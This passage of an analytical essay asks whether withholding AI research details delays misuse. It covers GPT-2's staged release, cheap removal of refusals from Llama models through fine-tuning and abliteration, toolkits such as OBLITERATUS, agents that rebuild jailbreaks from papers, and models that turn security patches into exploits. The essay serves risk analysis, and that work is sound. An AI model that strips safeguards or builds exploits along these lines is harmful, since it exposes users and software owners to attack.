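The model leaves out several things. Republishers need time to rebuild the artifact, so the rate should start near zero, and it may fall again if people lose interest. Their decisions also aren't independent, since one new tool can enable hundreds of people to rebuild the artifact on the same day. Some people share an artifact only with friends or sell it to criminals, which ends the protection against some misusers but not all.

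### Work that nobody can copy

Republishing greatly weakens the protection from withholding details of a digital artifact, because copies cost almost nothing. Once one person rebuilds the artifact and shares it, others don't have to rebuild it. High computing costs don't change this much, since one person can pay to train a model and share the weights.

Physical work is different because each misuser has to repeat it. Bostrom and colleagues recall that in the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. Readers no longer had to work it out themselves, but any who wanted a bomb would still have had to make it. Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state could build one.

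The obstacle to misuse in such cases is mostly the physical work, which is there whatever the researcher publishes. If a biologist withholds a gene sequence, someone else can still publish it, and then the remaining protection is the difficulty of the laboratory work. Withholding a detail adds lasting protection only if that detail is also hard to copy, as hands-on skill is.

### What a month is worth

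Suppose 100 people each plan one attack with a withheld exploit, and someone else publishes it after a month. If all users have installed a patch by then, none of the attacks works. If no fix exists, everyone who hasn't lost interest attacks a month late.

Real-world records suggest that delay alone may not prevent many attacks. Researchers who studied security alerts from 960 firms reported on a London School of Economics blog that full and limited disclosure led to about the same total number of attacks. Attacks started sooner under full disclosure, but they also ended sooner.

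Withholding an exploit can delay defenders as well as attackers. If it delays attackers by four weeks but developers need two extra weeks to write and test a patch without the exploit, defenders gain only two weeks. If developers need five extra weeks, defenders would have been better off with full publication. Giving the exploit privately to the developers avoids this problem, provided that they are few enough to reach and can keep it secret.

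Many problems can be fixed, but not with a quick patch. A company worried about cloned voices can require staff to call back on a known number before they transfer money. One company could introduce that rule within a month, but it might take years for most companies to adopt it. If withholding details delayed misuse by a month, it would protect the quickest few companies and leave the rest almost as exposed as before.

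## Withheld AI models and how soon equivalents appeared

Since 2019, AI companies and researchers have withheld several models or the means of making them. The wait for a public equivalent has ranged from none to many months.

| Case | What the developers withheld | Rebuild cost | Public equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Largest model, training code, data | About $50,000 of computing | After six to nine months |
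| Llama 2-Chat without refusals, October 2023 | Altered weights, data, exact method | Under $200 | Similar models already public |
| Refusal directions, April 2024 | Apparently only the altered weights | Under $5 | After about 11 days |
| OBLITERATUS, February 2026 | Code, for 20 days | Unknown | Similar tools already public |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model itself | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars | Same-class model with safeguards after about two months |

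The cost of rebuilding GPT-2 covers training a whole model, while the next two figures cover small changes to models that their developers had already made freely available.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs on many subjects, which was new in 2019. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It also withheld the training code and dataset, but published a technical paper and a much smaller model. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organizations could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such models.

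Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out on November 5, as Synced (2019) reported.

Rebuilding the model took less expertise than one might expect. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had never worked with this type of model before the attempt he described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, and Google gave him the computing power for the main training run. He planned to publish his version on July 1 unless somebody convinced him not to. According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), he eventually decided against it.

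Others held back too. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two master's students at Brown University released one between OpenAI's August and November releases. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. The students had no previous experience with language models, yet their version scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried.

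The Brown team saved work by adapting the code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover's developers had also held back their largest versions, but their code supplied much of what OpenAI had left out. Withholding code does less to prevent replication if another lab publishes similar code.

Gokaslan and colleagues said they published because many other people could rebuild the model and because large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. The first reason is the one Shevlane and Dafoe distrust, that somebody else will publish anyway. At least until August, most of the groups that could have published had chosen not to, but one team's release was enough to make an equivalent model public.

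OpenAI used the delay to share the larger models with four research organizations, which studied how people respond to machine-written text, how extremists might use it, how biased it is and how to detect it. In Cornell University's study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies.

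People learned more from this work about the danger than about how to stop it. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. The detector it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. Withholding the model probably hampered detection research less than the Brown team feared, since OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples of text from each version in May.

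When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" after nine months of monitoring, during which mostly smaller versions were public. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* adds that skilled actors are especially hard to observe. Even perfect monitoring could not have shown how much misuse would have followed a full release in February, and the same limit applies to every withheld model.

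Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's attempt at a gradual release of GPT-2 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the approach as a precedent, since the field had few examples of how to handle risky research. The gradual release may have been useful practice even if GPT-2 itself was harmless. OpenAI's own report concluded that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy.

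A similar delay would be much harder to achieve now. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, noted that by May 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had published code that could train the smallest GPT-2 for $20. OpenAI never withheld that version, and it is about a twelfth of the size of the largest one, so the $20 isn't directly comparable with the students' $50,000. Still, training a model of a given size had clearly become far cheaper.

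Leaks can also spare people the cost of rebuilding a model. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Llama 2-Chat without its refusals

Meta's Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when it came out in 2023, and Meta had worked hard to train the chat version to refuse harmful requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid that training with one rented GPU (the type of chip that runs AI models) and less than $200. They trained the model further by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the rest unchanged. Their version refused only 5 of 520 harmful requests on one test and did about as well as the original on tests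 of general ability.

The team withheld the altered weights, the training data and the exact method. They distinguished the risk that someone would misuse their model directly from the risk that someone would copy the work and misuse the result. In an accompanying post, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, they said that the basic idea, the cost and the results were enough to make their point. They wanted Meta to reconsider publishing the weights of powerful models.

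Whether it persuaded anyone is another matter. Meta released the weights of Llama 3 the following April.

Before Lermen and colleagues finished their work, other developers had released roughly equivalent versions of Llama 2 that would help with almost anything. Most had used a simpler method. They started with the base Llama 2 model, which Meta had also published and had not trained to refuse requests, and trained it to follow instructions using examples without refusals. Lermen and colleagues found that these models refused slightly more often than their own but still answered the large majority of harmful requests. Partly for this reason, they judged the risk of direct misuse to be low.

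I'd be wrong to call these models perfect substitutes.

One of the two models the team named had 7 billion parameters, a tenth the size of the largest Llama 2-Chat. The team noticed that their bigger models gave more relevant and better-reasoned answers, so withholding the 70-billion-parameter version may have kept a somewhat better tool out of circulation.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether to publish at all. One had found the same weakness and kept quiet, arguing that nobody should publicize a safety problem without a solution. Another said their team planned to take similar results privately to politicians. Lermen replied that somebody first had to show clearly that safety training doesn't survive this treatment. Meanwhile, a separate team had published similar results on smaller models, using only 100 harmful examples. Silence from one team would have changed little because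 so many people were finding the same thing at once.

Nobody could use the delay to repair Llama 2-Chat, because people already had the weights. Lermen and colleagues knew of no technique that provably removes dangerous abilities from a language model without damaging the rest of it.

The cost of removing a model's refusals kept falling. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed them from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. He estimated that such work had taken hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The $2.50 figure excludes the training examples, which came from two private collections built for earlier projects. An outsider would have had to find or write their own, so withholding the data still made replication somewhat harder.

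### Refusal directions and the spread of abliteration

Abliteration removed even that obstacle, since it needs no example answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described the underlying finding in a post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on April 27, 2024. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, followed on June 17. It covered 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

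The team published their code but apparently not the altered models, since Volkov had to get a set of weights from them privately. They argued that the work did not substantially change the risks from open-weight models, because people could already remove refusals cheaply by other means.

Other people took up the technique before the paper was out. A high-quality abliterated version of Llama 3 70B appeared about 11 days after the post and, by Volkov's count, 20 days after Meta released the original. On May 21 its maker, FailSpy (2024), released *abliterator.py*, a programming library for the technique. On June 4 mlabonne announced a tutorial and another finished model in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. Someone who wanted an uncensored model in June didn't have to understand the research, write any code or rent a GPU.

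With the code public and equivalents appearing within days, developers had practically no time to prepare.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. These numbers weaken the argument that publication changed little. That argument holds for determined misusers, who could already have retrained a model for a few dollars. It is weaker for casual users, because an easier technique leads more people to share models with their safeguards removed. But many of those users would otherwise have downloaded a retrained model, so the number of abliterated models overstates what the discovery added.

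OpenAI used a delay differently with gpt-oss, postponing its release in July 2025 to run more safety tests. It trained a version of the model to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that even this version was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Such a test doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. If OpenAI's judgment was right, the hundreds of versions stripped of safeguards that followed the release did limited harm, though Özcan and colleagues object that no outsider oversaw the decision.

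### OBLITERATUS and hosted services

On February 13, 2026, a researcher known as elder_plinius announced OBLITERATUS, a toolkit for removing refusals from open-weight models. The code followed on March 5, according to Positive Technologies' *A tool for bypassing LLM censorship has been released publicly* (2026). The 20-day delay looks more like the time between a demonstration and a finished product than an attempt to protect anyone. The developer said that "every open-weight model release is also an uncensored model release."

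The toolkit can be used in six ways, including through a web page, and it checks whether the alteration worked. How hard it would be to rebuild hardly matters, because libraries and tutorials for the same job had been public for almost two years. But it could change how many people are able to produce a stripped model on the day a new model comes out. Heretic, the one-command program, has the same aim.

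Hosted services remove the remaining technical work, since their customers need neither a powerful computer nor knowledge of how to alter a model. It makes no difference to these customers whether a researcher withheld the weights or the code. Unlike a model file on someone's laptop, however, a hosted service has an operator who can block customers and whom the authorities can find.

### Claude Mythos Preview

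Anthropic faced a different situation in April 2026, when it restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and, through a program called Project Glasswing, gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software. It controlled who could use the model rather than relying on withheld details to slow replication, and only a few companies could afford to train an equivalent.

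*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in its ability to exploit software flaws, which suggests roughly how long competitors might have needed to catch up. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

The selected organizations therefore had a head start of about two months. Unlike Meta's customers, they had a use for it, because any software flaw they found and fixed would stay fixed. It is less clear how much they gained, since Epoch AI found only an uncertain practical improvement in the ability to find flaws, which defenders need first.

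Anthropic also chose how the restriction ended. It could add safeguards to the June model and tighten them later, which OpenAI could not do after the Brown students published their own model.

### Barriers built into the weights

A developer who wants to release weights could try to make the model's refusals hard to remove. This barrier wouldn't depend on secrecy, and it would apply to everyone who downloads the model.

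Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two leading defenses against attackers who retrain a model. TAR rehearses attacks during training so that the model keeps refusing after somebody retrains it. SEAM links harmful and ordinary abilities, so that retraining the model for harm also makes it worse at everything else. Instead of retraining the model, Kuo and colleagues tried abliteration and a simple trick that supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

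Abliteration was usually the stronger of the two. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to three standard sets of harmful requests, before and after abliteration.

| Test | No added protection | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

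Across all the model sizes and families tested, the attacks succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time. SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three tests. TAR did better, but its results are harder to interpret because the TAR-protected model already gave harmful answers to 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack, and the paper reports 33% in one place and 77% in another for what appears to be the same attack on the same test.

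The figures also overstate the attacker's success somewhat. Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 altered versions of each model and counted a success if any one of them answered. But ten versions, chosen by testing them on other requests, still achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. The tests also don't measure whether the harmful answers would have been useful to anyone.

The team then developed its own defense, which trains a model to keep refusing after abliteration. Added to the existing methods, it reduced the attacks' success by 10% to 20%, but most attacks on a SEAM-protected model would still work. The protections also generally made the models worse at following ordinary instructions. Özcan and colleagues accept that critics have found such weaknesses, but think it is far too early to give up on the approach.

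Kuo and colleagues say the protections fail because training a model to refuse doesn't remove the dangerous knowledge it has learned, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data might protect a model for longer, because an attacker would have to add it back. Researchers did this by retraining Evo 2 on human viruses, but it takes suitable data and more skill than running a program.

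Built-in barriers share one weakness with withheld details. The developer has to finalize the barrier by the day of release, while attackers can use any technique invented later, and the first person to break it can share the result with everyone. A barrier therefore has to be one that very few people can break. Raising the cost of removing a model's barrier from $5 to $50,000 would be a great achievement by current standards, but it would only match the cost of rebuilding GPT-2 in 2019, which two students managed with donated computing time.

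## Experiments on rebuilding jailbreaks from papers alone

Most jailbreaks cost far less to rebuild than a model like GPT-2, because the attack is usually a short program that writes prompts and sends them to a chatbot, which doesn't take expensive computing. *Jailbreak Foundry*, by Zhicheng Fang and colleagues, tests how much the original code helps someone who already has the paper. It is the closest anyone has come to directly measuring how much difference withholding code makes.

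### Thirty rebuilt attacks

The system divides the work among three AI agents. One reads the paper and writes a detailed plan. Another turns the plan into a program and checks that it runs. The third, an auditor, compares the program with the plan line by line and sends it back if anything is missing or different. If the original authors published working code, the agents read it but don't run it. Fang's team then tried each rebuilt attack on the AI model the original paper had targeted and compared the success rate with the published one.

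The system rebuilt 30 attacks from papers from 2023 to 2025. It took 28.2 minutes per attack on average, and 96 minutes for the slowest. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than those of the published attacks.

That average makes the copies look more exact than they were, because high and low results cancel out. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the average gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. The system made a second round of repairs to attacks that had fallen more than 10 points short, and kept the repaired version only if it did at least as well. It did not correct attacks that overshot, so the procedure pushed the average up. A misuser would probably also repair only the weak attacks, and could use the published success rate to tell whether something was still missing.

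Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable public code, so the agents had only the paper. The team doesn't report an average for these eight, but their individual results average 86% success, about 4.5 points below the published 90%. The 22 attacks with public code came out about 2 points above their published rates. The eight also needed an average of four rounds of writing and auditing, compared with three for the others, so the missing code probably delayed the system by minutes rather than hours.

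### What the authors' code adds

Those two groups contain different attacks, so the code may not explain the difference between them. For a cleaner comparison, the team rebuilt five attacks both with and without the authors' code. The table identifies each attack only by the length of its rebuilt program. Each rate without code is the rate with code minus the reported gain.

| Rebuilt program | As published | Rebuilt without code | Rebuilt with code | Gain from code |
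|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 118 lines | 87% | 91% | 96% | 5 points |
| 501 lines | 82% | 82% | 87% | 5 points |
| 665 lines, variant A | 48% | 54% | 64% | 10 points |
| 665 lines, variant B | 68% | 53% | 88% | 35 points |
| 1,385 lines | 100% | 51% | 100% | 49 points |
| Average given in the paper | 77.0% | 66.5% | 86.3% | 19.8 points |

(The five individual gains average 20.8 points, so the paper's figures don't quite agree with each other.)

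The 19.8-point gain overstates what a misuser loses when researchers withhold their code. Releasing it would have given the misuser an attack that worked about as well as the published one, so the loss is the 10.5-point difference between 77.0% and 66.5%. The rest of the gain came from the agents improving on four of the five attacks when they could read the code.

Two attacks account for the whole loss. On the other three, the agents roughly matched or beat the published rate from the paper alone.

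Missing code matters most for complex attacks, because their papers omit more details. Fang's team found that the agents could usually get the main idea from the text and needed the code mainly for small choices, such as default settings and the exact form of the instructions. A longer program has more of these choices, and one bad guess can spoil the steps that follow. If an agent guesses each unstated choice correctly 90% of the time, it gets everything right 81% of the time with two choices, but only 35% with ten. Length doesn't fully predict how much the code helps, since the two variants of the 665-line program gained very different amounts from it.

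Even the attack whose success rate fell the most still worked on about half of the test requests. A researcher trying to confirm the published result would call that a failure, but someone who wants harmful answers might be content with half of them, especially if another jailbreak works on the rest.

*CIPHER* (2026) found a similar pattern in jailbreaks of image generators. It rebuilt seven attacks that had public code and missed the published success rates by 1.4 points on average. For four attacks without public code, the average miss was 6.6 points, though at least one rebuilt version did better than the original. The rebuilt version of another attack missed by 10.9 points because the original relied on a specially trained model, and neither that model nor its training data was public. An agent can often guess a missing setting from the text, but replacing a trained model also takes data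 and computing power.

### Reasons for caution

Among the five attacks, Fang's team deliberately included those whose rebuilt versions had most outperformed the originals. The agents had used the authors' code for those versions, so this selection probably exaggerates the benefit of code. Two of the five are also variants of the same attack, so the average is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general.

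Most of the targets were old, too. In 28 of the 30 comparisons with published rates, the target was GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The team also tried all 30 attacks on ten models under identical conditions, and the average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, although another worked 94% of the time. An attack that is easy to copy faithfully isn't much use if newer models resist it. AI models also judged whether each attack had succeeded, and their verdicts don't establish that the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

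The experimenters were experts who had written a shared library that supplied 82.5% of the code for the average attack. A beginner with only a paper would have to find or write a substitute, but the team has published its code, so beginners can now use the same library. *Jailbreak Foundry* is meant to keep safety tests up to date, and its developers acknowledge that it may also make misuse easier. A tool like this can make many attacks easier to rebuild at once, including ones whose authors withheld their code.

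Access to strong AI models still mattered for the harder attacks. When the team switched the planning agent from Google's Gemini 3 Pro to Kimi K2.5, a more openly available model, success on the most complex attack they tested fell from 100% to 46%. On a simple attack with no public code, success rose slightly, from 79% to 82%. The team changed only one agent at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what someone could do with open models alone. These models are also about a year old, and newer ones can probably fill in more of the details that papers leave out.

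### AI agents rebuilding other research

AI agents look less capable in experiments on ordinary research. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents try to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The researchers grouped the papers by what their authors had released.

| What the authors had released | Best agent's success rate |
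|---|---:|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Each attempt cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per confirmed success. The three groups contain different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole drop. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so their results are weak evidence about the best agents.

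A larger computing budget might not have helped much, since failed attempts used only 29% of theirs on average. The most common mistake was to write the program without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Better procedures may fix that. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) made agents record evidence for each of a paper's claims before they could finish. In 12 runs, the agents matched all 158 targets they had recorded, but the runs covered only four papers.

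Strong agents still struggle to reproduce experiments outside AI research. In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave ten of them 93 experiments in fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics, along with the specialist software but not the original workflow. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 14% of the experiments and earned 59% of the available credit on average. Agents did worst at producing evidence that supported the original paper's claim.

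Jailbreaks are easier to rebuild. A jailbreak program usually doesn't need to train a model or simulate anything, and a single reply from the target can show whether it works. The standard of success is also lower. In 76 of Salunkhe and colleagues' 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but failed because its number fell outside the allowed range. A rebuilt jailbreak would still be usable if it worked slightly less often than the original.

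Missing details can keep an astronomer from reproducing a published result without stopping a misuser, who can use any version of a method that works. In an astronomy experiment, *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) found that 11 of 13 papers in *Nature* left something ambiguous that prevented a unique reproduction. In a closer study of another paper, 12 reasonable versions of the analysis ran successfully, but only one recovered the published value.

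Agents do better when they have the original data and lack only the code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 social-science papers, but not the results or the original code. The three best agents got the direction of an effect right more than 85% of the time, and the strongest reproduced over 40% of the numbers exactly. Most errors came from incomplete descriptions in the papers, much as in the complex jailbreaks. These were favorable cases, because other researchers had already confirmed that all 48 papers could be reproduced.

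Removing only part of the code can make an experiment much harder for AI agents to rebuild, at least for older models. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, deleted functions, which are self-contained pieces of a program, from the code for four AI papers. The best agent restored the experiment 36.5% of the time with one function missing, but only 9.6% of the time with two. If the two gaps had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 13% (36.5% squared). Agents did fairly well with one function missing even if they couldn't see the paper, because the surrounding code gave them clues. Withholding just one piece may therefore protect less than it seems.

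Developers can also train models to fill such gaps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model to recreate figures from papers within an hour, using OpenAI's Codex to write the code. It scored 8% higher than Codex alone and 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement came from training on a few hundred ordinary replication tasks, so people who never intend to build attacks could still make them easier to rebuild.

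*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) describes a 19-day event at which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check papers from another leading AI conference. They fully reproduced 266 of the 2,226 papers they examined, or 12%. That is a low success rate for any one paper, but hundreds of people now have the tools to try rebuilding a jailbreak, and withholding the code fails once one of them succeeds and publishes the result.

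### Papers that withhold details on purpose

None of these experiments tested a set of papers whose authors had deliberately removed details to hinder misuse. The eight attacks without usable code in Fang's study came from seven papers, which may have lacked code for many reasons, and their authors still wanted readers to understand the method. Many jailbreak papers also print the prompts that contribute most to the attack's success, and the planning agent copies these word for word. It could not do this with a paper like Owiredu-Ashley's, which omits the successful prompts.

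Davies and colleagues' trial with research engineers came closest to such a test. Their attack was complex, and rebuilding it from the public paper still took substantial work. Fang's results suggest that withholding is most effective for complex attacks like this one. For a simple attack, researchers would probably have to withhold the prompts or part of the method as well as the code, because the agents performed as well or nearly as well without the code.

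The available measurements suggest that withholding the central idea would hinder agents more. *Reconstruction* (2026) gave seven leading AI models only a paper's reference list and asked them to propose its main idea. Across 643 papers, individual models succeeded 3.4% to 15.0% of the time. When several models proposed ideas and reviewed each other's, the average rose to 36%. These were ordinary research ideas, and an AI model judged the matches, so the figures may not carry over to attacks. Withholding the idea also removes most of the benefit of publishing, since defenders can't prepare for an attack they haven't heard of.

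## Experiments on turning security patches into exploits

A security patch partly discloses the flaw it fixes, even if nobody publishes a description of the flaw or any exploit code. Attackers can compare the program before and after the change, a technique called patch diffing, to find where the flaw was and work out what the old version did wrong. This makes a patched software flaw harder to keep secret than a new attack on an AI model, whose discoverer can withhold the central idea.

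Open-source projects give attackers more information because they publish readable code changes, often before users can install the new version. Companies that keep their source code private, as Microsoft does with Windows, release only compiled files, which lack most of the names and comments that make code easy to follow. *PoCEvolve* (2026), which presents a system for writing proofs of concept from fixes alone, reports that the fix is often the main information available to outsiders.

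Patch diffing used to be slow, specialized work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some older figures for "N-days", flaws that are already public but that some users haven't patched. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit, and the other nine took less. These figures include any time before an attacker started work, so they probably overstate how long the work took.

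### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how quickly AI models could do the same job. They chose 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. For each fix, the models got the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and two test builds, one from before the fix and one from after. The models had no internet access and saw neither the advisory nor the private bug report. The researchers also removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written to check the fix.

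A model first had to write a proof of concept that crashed the old build but not the new one. A full exploit also had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code can't normally reach, again only on the old build.

The Windows tests covered 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The models got the compiled files from before and after each fix, Microsoft's short advisory, and the output of standard tools that partly reconstruct the code. A full exploit had to start from an ordinary user's account and take complete control of the machine. The researchers reran each submission on a fresh machine and used another AI model to look for cheating.

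| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firefox flaws triggered | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox flaws fully exploited | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Windows flaws triggered | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows flaws fully exploited | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

The team tested the public models with the models' safeguards turned off, and Opus 4.8 did best. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each produced one Firefox exploit. Opus 4.5 produced none and triggered only two of the 18 flaws.

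Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla released the patched browser 18 days after publishing the fix that the exploit was based on, so an attacker with the same model would have had more than two weeks before ordinary users could install the fix. The median delay for the 18 fixes was 19 days, which is short by industry standards.

Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reported that the eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, about $2,000 each, and that the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating an organization's computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

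The reported times apply only if someone runs all the attempts at once. For each flaw, Xiao and colleagues counted only the fastest of three trials. Their figure of roughly 12 hours for eight Firefox exploits is the time taken by the slowest of the eight. Someone who tried the flaws one after another would need longer.

The results also cast doubt on how companies decide which patches are urgent. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and took full control of the machine through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited.

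### From a test build to a working browser

Xiao and colleagues attacked a stripped-down version of Firefox's JavaScript engine rather than the whole browser because that made the results easier to check. An attacker who takes over the engine in the real browser still faces other protections. The Windows exploits only work for someone who can already run programs on the machine. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations, most criminals couldn't have used it to produce an exploit for $2,000.

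A later experiment answered two of these objections. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests at the research group Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The model built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

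Mozilla tries to make such attacks harder by describing security fixes as ordinary improvements, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news report on the study. This didn't help much here. The researchers told the model to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users, and on its own it identified the security fixes and chose which to attack.

The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox needed both the patches and a second, unpublished flaw, which got the model past the browser's remaining protections. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so later attacks should be harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed, even though the team spent around $100,000 on them.

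The $1,000 also excludes most of the project's cost. The team spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, or more than $16,000 for each of the six versions, including building a realistic test environment and trying things out. A criminal starting from nothing would have to repeat some of this preparation, but only once, and anyone who had done it could share the setup with others.

Keeping the strongest models away from attackers seems to have delayed them by only months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts GLM 5.3 about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Its safeguards are also weak. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*), and Ament's team encountered no refusals.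 In November 2026, Google also reported an AI framework that turned patches into exploits with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

### Cheaper exploits for simpler software

For less protected software, AI systems were already writing exploits for a few dollars in 2025. *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?* (valmarelox, August 2025) describes a system that took 10 to 15 minutes and cost about $1 per flaw. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of software flaws.) The system reads the advisory and the patch, then writes an exploit and a small application that uses the vulnerable package. It revises both until the attack works, then tries the exploit on the patched package. This last step is needed because the AI sometimes put a new flaw into the application and exploited that instead.

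The blog post reports 10 working exploits but not how many flaws the team tried. The applications are also favorable targets, since the system built them to be vulnerable. A real program might use the same package without exposing the flaw to an attacker.

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues ran a much larger test in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025). Their system, CVE-GENIE, takes a catalog entry, rebuilds the vulnerable software, and writes an exploit and a program to check that the exploit works. It succeeded on 428 of 841 flaws in open-source software, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. If that average includes the failures, each success cost a little over $5. In an earlier project they cite, security experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws in Linux, or about ten hours each.

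CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of flaws in libraries, the reusable packages that other programs draw on, compared with 45% in web applications and 18% in desktop applications. Some of these successes were modest. For one flaw, making a library crash on unusual input counted as a success.

Ullah and colleagues published the system and all the exploits, so exploit code is now public for any flaw whose original finder had withheld it. They included only flaws with a public patch and argued that the material would help defenders test their tools more than it would help attackers.

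Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, tried a harder target, the Linux kernel. Given only a patch, their system crashed the unpatched kernel for 56 of 100 flaws that people had already shown to be exploitable. An attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average. The system succeeded on 29% of the flaws that depend on two things happening at almost exactly the same moment, compared with 64% of the rest.

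### Why hardened targets cost more

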